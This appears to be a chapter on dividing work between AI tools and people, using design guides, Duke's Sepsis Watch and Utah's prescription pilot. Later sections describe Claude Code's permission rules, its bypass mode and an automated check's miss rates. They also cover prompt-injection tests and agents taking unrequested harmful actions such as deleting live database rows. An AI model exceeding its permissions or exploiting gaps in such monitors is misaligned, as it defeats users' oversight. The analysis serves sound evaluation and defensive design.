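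Subramonyam, Im and colleagues interviewed 21 designers, engineers and managers from 14 organisations for *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022). The interviewees' AI projects rarely began with users' needs. More often, designers looked for a good use for a new capability, partly because they found it hard to specify an AI product before knowing what the model could do. Successful teams dealt with this difficulty by committing to a solution later.

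The boundary can also move while a team designs the screens. *How Experienced Designers of Enterprise Applications Engage AI as a Design Material* (Yildirim, Kass and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for classifying financial transactions. At first the AI classified the common ones and staff classified the rest. While working on the staff's interface, the designers realised that the AI could also get many of the uncommon ones right, so they had staff confirm or correct its answers instead. This made the work faster, but the design now depended on how many of the AI's errors staff caught, which a gain in speed doesn't measure.

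### Four guides and what they leave out

Several organisations and researchers have published guides to these choices. The guides differ mainly in whose interests they cover and how early in a project they apply.

Google's People + AI Guidebook, first published in 2019, is one of the main industry sources that Subramonyam and colleagues drew on when they collected 280 guidelines. It distinguishes automating a task from augmenting the person who does it. Automation suits tasks that people find tedious or dangerous, or can't do at all. Augmentation suits tasks that people enjoy or feel responsible for, and tasks where the stakes are high or people's preferences are hard to put into words. This is sensible advice when a product's user also bears the consequences, but it is less helpful for the luggage tool, because the handler uses the tool and the traveller loses the money.

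GitLab, which sells software for developing and releasing code, advises customers to sort the steps of a workflow by risk and reversibility. People should keep decisions that are hard to undo, have serious consequences or depend on values and context that an agent lacks. Agents should get well-defined work if somebody can check the result and mistakes are easy to reverse. For each step given to an agent, the team should write down where the agent must stop and hand over to a person. GitLab compares this to how engineers settle, long before launch, which decisions a spacecraft may make alone after it separates from its rocket and before it can contact the ground.

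The company also wants one named individual, rather than a team or a role, to be responsible for the outcome. This prevents people from assuming that someone else is watching the tool. But the named person needs the power to change or stop it. Without that power, they would be a "moral crumple zone", a person who is blamed for failures they had little control over.

The sorting takes a few hours and requires no special knowledge. But like the cost rule, it doesn't specify whose losses count, so a team that considers only the insurer's losses could assign refusals to the agent.

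Kawakami and colleagues start earlier, by asking whether a public agency should build the tool at all. Between November 2022 and June 2023 they worked with 32 people from four US agencies and three community advocacy groups: seven agency leaders, seven developers or analysts, seven front-line workers and 11 advocates. This work produced 132 questions about goals, law and society, data, and the organisation itself. For one question, participants imagine that the tool achieves its target perfectly, then say what problems this would create elsewhere. For the insurer, one answer might be that instant refusals would overwhelm the two people who handle complaints.

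The questions are meant to start discussions, so a team can't answer them with yes or no. That makes them harder to treat as paperwork but leaves the team to decide how much each answer matters. Kawakami and colleagues provide a template for recording the recommendation and the evidence behind it.

Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, focuses more on the jobs around the tool. He revised eight rules of thumb for sociotechnical design that he, Jahnke and Nolte had published in 2022. They had checked the original rules against 306 problems from 13 cases, only one of which involved AI, so Herrmann added points from 18 papers on human-centred AI. People should be able to see how work is progressing, for example, and vary how they do it. A handler who doesn't understand an output should be able to ask a colleague or a developer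 as well as read the tool's own explanation. He also prefers temporary interventions to a single stop button, because halting a whole process can be dangerous when some of the people involved don't know it has stopped.

| Guide | What a team might ask about refusing claims | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People + AI Guidebook | Do handlers find refusals tedious, or feel responsible for them? | The interests of travellers, who don't use the tool |
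| GitLab's sorting | Can somebody check a refusal and cheaply reverse it? | Whose losses count, and what error rate is acceptable |
| Situate AI Guidebook | What evidence shows that refusals are the problem? | How to weigh the answers against one another |
| Herrmann's heuristics | Will handlers still understand, vary and learn from the work? | Fairness to people outside the organisation |

Herrmann acknowledges the last gap. Sociotechnical design has mostly focused on people inside the system, and he suggests it may need another principle to include everyone else. He also drew his revision from published guidelines, so it hasn't yet been checked against real AI projects the way the original rules were checked against older technology.

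### Whether guides change what teams do

In the best-known experiment on a related question, telling people to consider a code of ethics did not significantly change their decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a series of short ethical dilemmas, and showed some of them the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. The result may not apply to teams that work through a set of questions in a meeting, because a code is much vaguer than such questions and the participants answered the survey alone, without discussion.

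Outside experiments, teams may never open the guide. Kawakami and colleagues cite research suggesting that organisations seldom adopt toolkits for responsible AI. They add that most toolkits assume somebody has already decided to build, which limits what a team can improve with them. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a study of AI ethics toolkits, recommends more help with non-technical work, such as involving people without technical training and persuading managers to allow time for it. That seems right, because a designer who learns from a guide that her team should interview refused travellers still needs funding for the interviews.

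Involving future users in writing a guide should make it fit their work better, but it doesn't show that the guide leads to better tools. The agencies that helped write the Situate questions planned to pilot them. A convincing test would compare agencies that use the questions with similar agencies that don't, and count the proposals each group rejected or substantially changed. Somebody would still have to judge whether the rejections were justified.

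### How much to write down

A team that takes all this advice could end up with a very long rulebook. Writers in the sociotechnical tradition warn against that. In 1976 the British social scientist Albert Cherns set out the principle of "minimal critical specification", that designers should identify what is essential and specify no more than that. They may have to be precise about what people must achieve, but seldom about how.

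People doing the work meet cases the designer didn't foresee, and a detailed procedure stops them from adapting. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, adds that management's rules only partly become everyday practice. Much of what staff do follows conventions they have worked out among themselves, often in informal conversation. If the insurer prescribes the order in which handlers open documents, and an airline then changes its report form, handlers will probably ignore the prescribed order without saying so.

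Auditors generally want fixed rules, because they can then take 200 refusals, compare each one with the rule and report how many broke it. If the insurer has told handlers only to "use good judgment", auditors have little to check. Travellers also have an interest in fixed rules, because two people with the same claim shouldn't get different answers depending on who handled it.

The insurer can satisfy much of both demands by fixing the conditions for a refusal and leaving the method to the handlers:

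| The insurer fixes | The handlers work out |
|---|---|
| Only a handler may refuse a claim | How to share out difficult claims |
| She must have the original documents | Which document to read first |
| She must record the reason for refusing | When to ring the traveller or ask a colleague |

An auditor can check everything in the first column, while the second leaves the handlers room to improve the work. An auditor may still object that one team rings every traveller and another rings nobody. If that difference affects who gets paid, the insurer should probably move phone calls to the first column.

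Cherns was writing about people, and his principle doesn't apply well to an agent's permissions. Handlers who may organise their own work will mostly stay within limits that everybody understands, but an agent with unnecessary access to the payment system may use it in ways that nobody intended. The insurer should therefore tightly specify what the tool can do and leave the handlers more freedom in how they work. Much office software does the opposite, giving the program broad access and the employee a fixed sequence of screens.

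### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina provides one of the best-documented examples of a team designing the work around an AI tool, in this case one for detecting sepsis. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that can cause organ failure and death. Early treatment matters, but the first signs resemble those of many other illnesses. Duke had already tried an automatic warning score, and nurses dismissed most of its alerts.

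Sendak, Elish and colleagues (2020) describe its successor, Sepsis Watch, in *"The Human Body Is a Black Box"*. Most of them had helped to build the tool, so theirs is an insiders' account. Sepsis Watch uses a deep-learning model to estimate from patients' records who in the emergency department is likely to develop sepsis. Besides making the estimate accurate, the team had to decide who would see it and what that person would do next.

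Sending alerts straight to the emergency physicians would have been the obvious choice, but they were busy and already received too many. The team instead chose nurses from the hospital's rapid response team, who specialise in patients whose condition is getting worse. The procedure worked roughly as follows:

1. The tool sorted patients by risk and displayed them on a tablet.
2. A rapid response nurse looked at the records of the patients at highest risk.
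3. She phoned the emergency physician responsible for the patient.
4. The physician decided whether to treat the patient for sepsis.
5. If treatment went ahead, the nurse used the tool to follow whether each recommended step happened on time.

The tool was decision support, level 2 on the five-level scale. It did not diagnose sepsis, order antibiotics or contact the physician, but it still influenced which patients received a second look, because a nurse had no particular reason to call about a patient with a low score.

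Using the telephone was a design choice too. A physician can dismiss a pop-up with one click, but she has to respond to a caller, and she can ask questions. But each call takes up the time of two skilled people.

In *Repairing Innovation*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Elish and Watkins (2020) studied the consequences for the nurses. The calls upset the usual hierarchy, because a nurse elsewhere in the hospital who hadn't examined the patient was now telling a physician to consider a diagnosis. Nurses learned to pick a good moment, read up on the patient before calling, and phrase the warning so that it didn't sound like an order. Elish and Watkins call this repair work, because it mends the disruption a new tool causes. This work wasn't part of the software, and an organisation could easily overlook it when estimating what the tool requires.

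To make their model trustworthy, Sendak and colleagues relied less on explaining its inner workings than on involving clinicians in defining the problem, respecting their discretion and asking for regular feedback. Physicians already use many treatments whose mechanism nobody fully understands. This approach is persuasive for a hospital where people can ring one another, but it would reassure a patient less, because she can't see those relationships.

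Sepsis Watch went into use in November 2018, and Duke later extended it to its two community hospitals. In 2025, Valan and colleagues published a test of the model on past records of about 205,000 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio. It ranked patients well at all four, scoring between 0.91 and 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. This is good evidence that the model works outside Duke, but a test on past records can't show whether an Ohio hospital would have nurses free to make the calls or physicians willing to listen to them.

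### Looking for uses that tolerate mistakes

Duke chose a problem in which a missed case can kill someone. Another group working in intensive care deliberately looked for easier problems. Its members, who included Nur Yildirim, the leader of the earlier study of enterprise designers, wrote *Sketching AI Concepts with Capabilities and Examples* (2024). The group wanted to avoid two common failures, in which data scientists think of tools nobody wants or medical experts think of tools nobody can build.

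The team held two brainstorming workshops. The first began with users' needs, the usual starting point for designers. In the second, participants also had a set of AI capabilities, with examples where a moderately accurate model would be useful. The team judged the second approach more productive, then developed one idea and showed it to potential users. The comparison is only suggestive, because the same team ran both workshops and had practice by the second.

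Suppose a tool predicts which patients will leave intensive care tomorrow, so that another ward can prepare a bed. Preparing a bed takes 15 minutes, and having it ready saves two hours of waiting. By the cost rule, the tool is worth using if more than one prediction in eight is right. At 70% accuracy, acting on ten predictions would take two and a half hours of preparation and save 14 hours of waiting.

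Low-risk uses like this one should be far more common than uses like sepsis prediction, and a team can learn from them without endangering anyone. Teams still need to monitor them, because a list meant for preparing beds can begin to influence when doctors discharge patients, for example if managers start asking why a patient on tomorrow's list is still in intensive care.

### Who has a say

In practice, some people can block a proposed boundary, and others never hear about it. The six steps leave this out, so they suggest that a team weighs the arguments and picks the best boundary.

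Managers control the money, and the designers in Yildirim and colleagues' workshops struggled to prove that AI would pay for itself, although they could usually see where it would help users. The need to prove a financial return favours uses that save measurable staff time over those that prevent a rare disaster or make a job better. One design director complained that companies promise to automate low-value tasks so that people can move to better jobs, "but no one designs what those jobs are". Designers also often join AI projects late, after someone else has chosen the problem.

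Front-line staff tend to join even later. Kawakami and colleagues found that most front-line workers at the agencies took no part in early discussions of a tool's goals. One participant said that these workers might fear for their jobs even though the agency didn't plan to replace them. Inviting them to the first meeting would address that fear better than giving them a leaflet about what algorithms can do. The people the agency serves have the least influence. Advocates helped write the Situate questions, but the current version is for agency staff to discuss among themselves.

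A team that consults widely may still limit discussion by how it schedules decisions. According to GitLab's *AI Section Product Development Flow*, the company's product teams classify each consequential decision as reversible or irreversible before reviewing it. Reversible decisions go ahead with a notice to the relevant reviewers, while lower-risk irreversible ones get a 48-hour window for comments. This is a sensible way to consult colleagues who read the same messages, but travellers or patients would need much longer, and someone would have to seek them out.

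Suppliers shape the decision through the settings they offer. If the insurer buys a finished claims product with only two settings, "recommend" and "decide", its team can't allow the tool to pay claims but forbid it to refuse them. The team would need to find this out before signing the contract, because it usually has little bargaining power afterwards.

### Journalists and the line around their work

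Professionals can carefully set boundaries around their own work and still lose control of an important part of it. For *The Great Wall of the Press*, Kuai and Karlsson (2026) interviewed 19 Chinese journalists in 2024, most of whom worked for state newspapers, broadcasters and news agencies, with a few at private outlets.

The journalists described a fairly consistent division. AI transcribed interviews, translated, summarised and cut sports broadcasts into short videos, while people kept news judgment and in-depth reporting. Some reasons concerned quality. One journalist spent a whole afternoon revising an AI-written text and concluded that writing it from scratch would have been quicker. Other reasons concerned accountability. A local manager at the national news agency said that "AI cannot take the blame". Confidentiality also mattered, and one broadcaster's legal channel barred staff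 from using ChatGPT for certain reports.

Managers, clients and politicians sometimes wanted AI to be used because people would notice it. State media were supposed to be seen "embracing AI", so some organisations showed off AI productions internally. A provincial television manager said clients wanted AI videos to look artificial, since a realistic dog, for example, would impress nobody. He had also found that supervisors took little interest in a virtual presenter who looked exactly like the real one they saw every day.

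Journalists had little power to refuse the most consequential use of AI. A video editor at a national broadcaster had to write a self-criticism after disgraced officials appeared beside senior leaders in one of her videos. After this incident, around 2022, all such content had to pass an AI check for politically sensitive people. Employers were using AI to help decide what could be published, even though the journalists had kept it out of editorial judgment in their own reporting.

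Most of these organisations also lacked the money and expertise to develop large AI systems, so they depended on companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu. "We are beneficiaries of technology, not developers", the television manager said. Kuai and Karlsson conclude that journalists negotiate the boundary from an unequal position. They interviewed 19 people, and what people say in interviews may differ from what they do. AI writing has also improved a great deal since 2024, so the objections about quality have probably weakened most. Better writing doesn't affect the political checks or the question of who takes the blame.

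### Deciding not to build

After the first few steps, a team may find that it shouldn't build the tool. Baumer and Silberman (2011), in *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, suggest three questions for recognising such cases. Could a simpler or non-technical approach work as well? Would the technology do more harm than the problem it addresses? Would it solve the real problem, or only a version that a computer can handle?

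The first question might lead the team to drop part of the luggage tool. The insurer could pay a fixed 400 euros for any suitcase that the airline confirms as lost, instead of using AI to estimate the value and age of every item. Some travellers would get slightly too much and others too little, but the insurer wouldn't need an estimate or a person to check it. Google's guidebook also lists situations in which AI is probably not the better choice, such as when people value predictability or when errors would have very serious consequences.

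Decisions not to build a tool are hard to study because they leave few traces. Managers also have an incentive to build, since they can present a working tool to the board, whereas a cancelled proposal looks like a failure even if it saved the company from a disaster. One analyst told Kawakami and colleagues of an "unexamined belief that an algorithm is always an improvement", and suspected that any discussion of the broader goals was happening in meetings the analyst wasn't invited to.

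Axon, which makes police body cameras, made one of the few well-known public decisions of this kind. In 2019 its outside ethics board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, because the technology wasn't reliable enough and didn't work equally well for all groups of people. Axon agreed not to sell it. But in December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that could match faces against a watch list. Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, told the Associated Press he worried that the company was going ahead without enough public debate or testing.

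The board had objected mainly to the technology's accuracy, so Axon could reasonably change its mind if the technology had become good enough. Because the board had published its reasons, outsiders could ask for evidence on the points it raised in 2019. A team that decides against a tool should therefore record why, and what would have to change before anyone proposes it again.

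## Building the boundary into permissions, defaults and handoffs

The luggage insurer's team has written a rule that only a handler may refuse a claim. The rule doesn't affect the tool until somebody turns it into code, settings and instructions. Some ways of doing this are much more reliable than others.

### Enforced and instructed limits

The team could add "never refuse a claim" to the model's instructions. The model would probably comply almost always, but it might misread an unusual claim or obey a sentence someone hid in an uploaded document, an attack known as prompt injection. Alternatively, the team could build the tool without a function for closing a claim unpaid. The model might still conclude that a claim should fail, but it could not close it unpaid.

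Designers can limit an AI tool through instructions, which work only if the model follows them, or through the software around the model, which enforces the limit. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can write instructions in a file that the agent reads and set permission rules for its tools. According to Anthropic's documentation, the permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", whereas instructions only shape what the agent tries to do.

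An allow rule lets the agent use a tool without asking, an ask rule makes it wait for confirmation, and a deny rule blocks it. The software applies deny rules first, so they override any conflicting permission. Anthropic explains that a deny rule can remove a whole tool, so that the model never sees it, or block only particular uses. Deny rules still apply in the mode that turns approval prompts off, which Anthropic calls "bypassPermissions".

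Enforced limits can have gaps too. According to IT guidance from the University of Vermont, a control on one route to a file doesn't automatically cover the others. The insurer might remove the function for closing claims and forget that the tool can still send letters. A traveller who gets a letter saying "we cannot pay for your suitcase" would take it as a refusal. The team should therefore test each limit on a copy of the system by telling the tool to do what the limit forbids.

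Software can check a payment against a 400-euro limit, but it can't reliably detect whether a letter is considerate. The insurer has to rely on instructions for qualities like consideration, and should enforce limits in software wherever a breach would do serious harm and the software can detect it.

### Access, approval points and escalation

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, describe six ways to adjust what an agent can do and how much it does without people. The luggage tool could use all six:

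| Method | In the luggage tool |
|---|---|
| Tool provisioning | The tool can read claims and order payments, but has no function for refusing |
| Tool fencing | The payment function rejects any amount above €400 |
| Write staging | Each payment waits as a draft for an hour, and a handler can cancel it |
| Checkpoint | Every hospital claim stops for a handler, however clear it looks |
| Escalation | The tool passes on a claim when it can't make sense of the receipts |
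| Delegation to another agent | A second agent translates foreign police reports without a person's help |

The payment cap holds whatever the model attempts, because the payment function itself checks the amount. An auditor can easily verify the approval checkpoint because it applies to every hospital claim. Escalation is less dependable because the agent has to recognise that it has reached its limit, so the insurer should base escalation on measured error rates, as it would for deferral.

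One of the paper's two examples is a public organisation's system that sorts incoming documents and emails them to the responsible unit. In one version, an expert had to approve each email. As the sorting became more accurate, the designers dropped this checkpoint and sent an expert only the documents sorted with low confidence. They chose not to hold emails as drafts, because the recipient could correct a mistake. That is reasonable for an invoice but less so for a letter about somebody's health, because the wrong colleague would have read it before correcting the mistake.

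In the other example, a tool matches applicants with public funding. The applicant corrects the tool's summary of her project before the search begins. If the tool can't establish whether she qualifies for a programme, it shows her the programme marked as unconfirmed and lets her judge. A handoff can therefore go to the person the decision affects, as long as she has the information to judge it. Safin and Balta report no error rates for either system, so the examples illustrate the methods but don't show how well they work.

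### Approving a command and approving a plan

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They can also ask the agent for a plan before it starts work, and they reject 39% of those plans.

Most commands are harmless, so the 97%, like the radiologists' override rate, doesn't show how carefully people check. Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts annoy people: 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

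A plan gives the developer more to judge than a request to approve a single edit. Suppose she wants a one-line fix to a function that charges tax twice, and the plan proposes rewriting the whole checkout. She can see the problem at once, whereas a prompt to edit one file halfway through the rewrite would look normal. Anthropic says users tend to care most about the overall strategy, and it designed its plan mode accordingly.

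The rejection rate doesn't show that people catch dangerous actions by reading plans. A developer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach, and a good plan may lead to a harmful command that nobody foresaw. Even if she approves the plan for the tax correction, the company needs an enforced limit on access to the live shop.

### An automated check in place of the prompt

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a second AI model that checks actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. A fast filter flags anything that might be dangerous, then a slower stage reasons about the flagged actions and clears those it judges harmless. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

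Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents, and misses on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many overreaching actions. This may be a sensible trade, since developers would probably switch off a check that blocked one harmless action in 12. But like the limits in the cost rule, it is a choice about whose time and whose losses matter. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. An independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

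When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, a case designers can easily forget, the software stops it. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the check should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

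### The test with planted commands

To compare the check with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew that it was an evaluation, but not what it measured. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. They then compared the testers' responses with the check's responses to the same commands. The published totals give this breakdown:

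| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check caught 89%. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so adding this kind of human review to the check would barely have helped. The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

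The testers had little to lose, and a developer whose own work is at risk may read more carefully, so 13.6% may be too low for her. The check may catch less than 89% in ordinary use, because the test commands were clearly dangerous and real mistakes can be harder to recognise. It caught 83% in the earlier test on 52 real actions. Still, the gap between people and the check is probably too large to disappear under fairer conditions. The decline over a session also fits what Bainbridge wrote about people who watch machines that rarely fail.

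Anthropic has an interest in the result because it built the check, ran the comparison and sells the product. Customers can give an agent more work if it doesn't keep stopping to ask, and Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. An outside group could repeat the test with developers working on their own projects and with planted commands the company hasn't seen.

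### What the comparison of live sessions can't settle

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. For example, developers might have kept manual approval for work on live systems, where mistakes do more damage.

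The researchers also looked only at sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. That makes the percentages hard to interpret. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of which contained serious harm. If the system flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe. The system might flag more auto-mode sessions just because they run longer. Nothing published shows that this happened, but the comparison doesn't rule it out. The comparison also relies on a model's ratings of how harmful each action was.

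A randomised rollout would be much more informative. Anthropic could start some new users in auto mode and others in manual mode, then count serious harm across all sessions, flagged or not.

### How the default changed

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. Anthropic planned to make the same change for Enterprise customers and those using Claude through a cloud provider, but they still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review it. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before their default changed.

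On the five-level scale, the default for individual actions moved from level 3 to level 4 or 5, depending on whether anyone is watching. Users can still choose manual mode, but many never open the settings, so the default sets the boundary for them. Designers should therefore have as much evidence for a default as for a fixed rule, especially when the default removes a person's sign-off.

The new default adds a check for developers who had turned the prompts off, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may reduce protection for those who read every command carefully. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. A developer at the online shop should therefore read the tax patch before it goes live, even if the agent wrote and tested it without interruption.

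### What experienced users do instead

Before auto mode became the default, many users had already stopped approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

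Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but other explanations also fit:

- Somebody who approves each action can stop the agent by saying no at a prompt, so she has less need to interrupt.
- Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more human input.
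- Manual approval was the default, so some users may simply have taken a while to find the setting they wanted.
- The most experienced users were unusual. Everyone in the comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, so reaching 750 sessions by February took about five a day.

Users interrupted the agent mostly for reasons other than danger. In 32% of cases, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. These interruptions show that users were paying attention, but they don't measure how many harmful actions users noticed or missed.

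Experienced users clearly checked fewer actions in advance. The study didn't measure what share of errors they caught, so it is unknown whether they supervised better overall. Researchers could measure that share by planting errors in sessions with automatic approval, as the insurer could do with its claims.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Handoffs could therefore depend less on a user watching the screen, although Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

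The company advises governments not to require human approval of every action, because such rules may slow work down without making anyone safer. It has an interest in avoiding such a requirement, but the test with planted commands supports its point. The advice fits software better than other work, because developers can run tests and undo most changes. A handler monitoring claims, for example, can't test whether a refusal was fair.

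### The same choices in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has separate settings for what it can access and when it must ask for permission. Teaching slides from UT Austin compare these settings with Claude Code's. In both products, a sandbox can confine the agent to certain files and network connections, and the computer's operating system enforces those limits.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
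|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Permission rules and a sandbox | Sandbox setting |
| When it must ask | Permission rules and modes | Approval policy |
| Automated review | Auto mode | Auto-review mode |
| Least restricted mode | Bypass permissions | Full Access |

Separate settings for when an agent must ask and what it can reach match the distinction that Feng and colleagues draw between autonomy and agency. The online shop could let an agent work all night without asking, as long as it can reach only a copy of the code. A single slider from "cautious" to "autonomous" would not let the shop adjust the two separately.

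Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection by running 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review mode. The developer Simon Willison, who worries more about prompt injection than accidental damage, responded that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem.

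The difference between the products in this test seems to come mostly from the models, so these results don't show that auto mode is the better check. Only 0.09% of attacks on Claude models succeeded without auto mode, so there was almost nothing for it to stop. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode, and Codex's Auto-review cut successful attacks by more than two thirds. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the figures.

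### Writing a handoff rule for a refund

An instruction such as "pass complex cases to a person" leaves the tool to determine which cases are complex. Li and Zhao argue in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) that organisations often give AI the normal procedure but not the exceptions that experienced staff know. Their method, O-I-B-A-R (open, is, but, action, result), leads to rules with three parts: the conditions that justify an action, a concrete case in which the action goes wrong, and the fact that distinguishes the two.

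In one example, a customer-support policy recommends acknowledging an upset customer's feelings before discussing a solution. One customer keeps asking how much money she will get back, and the tool's repeated sympathy makes her angrier. The tool should have found out whether she wanted to be heard or to know the amount.

The same method works for the refund itself. Suppose the shop that charged tax twice uses an AI tool to answer refund requests and once refunded a customer whose bank had already returned the money.

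| Part of the rule | For the second tax charge |
|---|---|
| The refund is justified when | The order shows two tax charges and the customer paid both |
| The refund is ruled out when | The customer's bank has already returned the extra charge |
| The tool must first establish | Whether any of the payment has gone back to the customer |

The second part has to add something new. "Don't refund an order with only one tax charge" just reverses the first part, but the shop's mistake revealed a fact nobody had thought to check.

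The third part determines when the tool hands a request to a person. If the payment records show that no money has gone back, the tool pays the refund. If they show that the bank returned the extra charge, the tool explains this to the customer. If the records are missing or contradictory, the tool passes the request to a person and asks whether the money has gone back. A rule with only the first part would treat a customer who isn't owed a refund the same as one whose payment status is unknown, so the tool might refuse a refund because a database was down.

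The person receiving the case needs the order, both charges and a note of which records the tool has searched. The shop also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. For a 12-euro refund, it could pay automatically after two days, since an occasional double payment costs little. For a 4,000-euro refund, it would probably keep the request open and tell the customer when to expect an answer.

The developer can put this rule in the model's instructions, but the shop can also enforce its most important part. The refund function could run only if the payment system has confirmed that the customer hasn't already been refunded. The model would still talk to the customer and gather the details, but a convincing message couldn't get it to skip the check.

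Li and Zhao have not yet tested whether such rules reduce mistakes or unnecessary handoffs. They also point out that the method depends on staff being honest about failures. If the record names the employee who approved the double refund, colleagues may keep quiet about the next exception, and the rule will look complete only because nobody reports what it misses. The shop could store the lesson separately from the employee's name.

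### Marking stages as human-only

Users may also want to set a boundary within their own work. For *Where Does the Human End?*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 Chinese digital painters, most of them every year from 2021 to 2025. One painter always sketched by hand, let AI add the base colours, then corrected and finished the picture herself. Another used AI for backgrounds but never for a character's face, because she would have felt she was approving someone else's work.

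Meng and colleagues propose letting artists mark stages or layers of a picture as human-only, AI-assisted or AI-generated, and change the markings from one project to the next. Software could enforce a human-only marking, for example by locking the layer that contains a face so that its AI functions can't alter the face by accident. If the marking is only a label, a buyer has to trust the artist unless the software also records edits.

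Locking the face layer wouldn't protect the artist from pressure from her clients, because she can unlock it whenever a deadline requires it. One illustrator in the study used to finish about one concept drawing a week and now makes three or four a day with AI, for roughly the same pay and with more requests for revisions.

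## How boundaries change after release

An organisation may change what a released tool is allowed to do by following a plan with a test at each stage. It may also adjust one setting at a time, without anyone noticing that the tool now makes a decision, whereas an artist who unlocks a layer to meet a deadline knows that she has moved the boundary. Some organisations take work back from a tool after trying it.

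### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is publicly carrying out a planned expansion of an AI tool's role. A state office can temporarily waive particular rules for one company in return for data. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic, whose AI tool renews prescriptions. Despite the word "draft" in the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. The service launched in January 2026.

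A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. The tool then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It cannot prescribe a new drug or change a dose. The original list of 192 drugs it could renew included ibuprofen, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but no controlled substances. The state has since removed butalbital, an ingredient in a headache medicine, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

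| Phase | Patients, in the signed agreement | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The decision-making boundary lies between phases one and two. From phase two on, a pharmacist can still question a renewal, but a physician no longer has to agree to it first.

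Under the original rule, 250 patients taking blood-pressure pills could have been enough to allow unsupervised renewals of blood thinners. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. Doctronic had already described the rule to Fortune (2026) in roughly this way in January, although the signed text differed.

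### Who is liable in Utah

A patient harmed by a wrong renewal keeps all her usual legal remedies. Companies in the programme must insure themselves or buy malpractice cover that includes the AI, and they may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Every renewal also carries a licensed physician's name.

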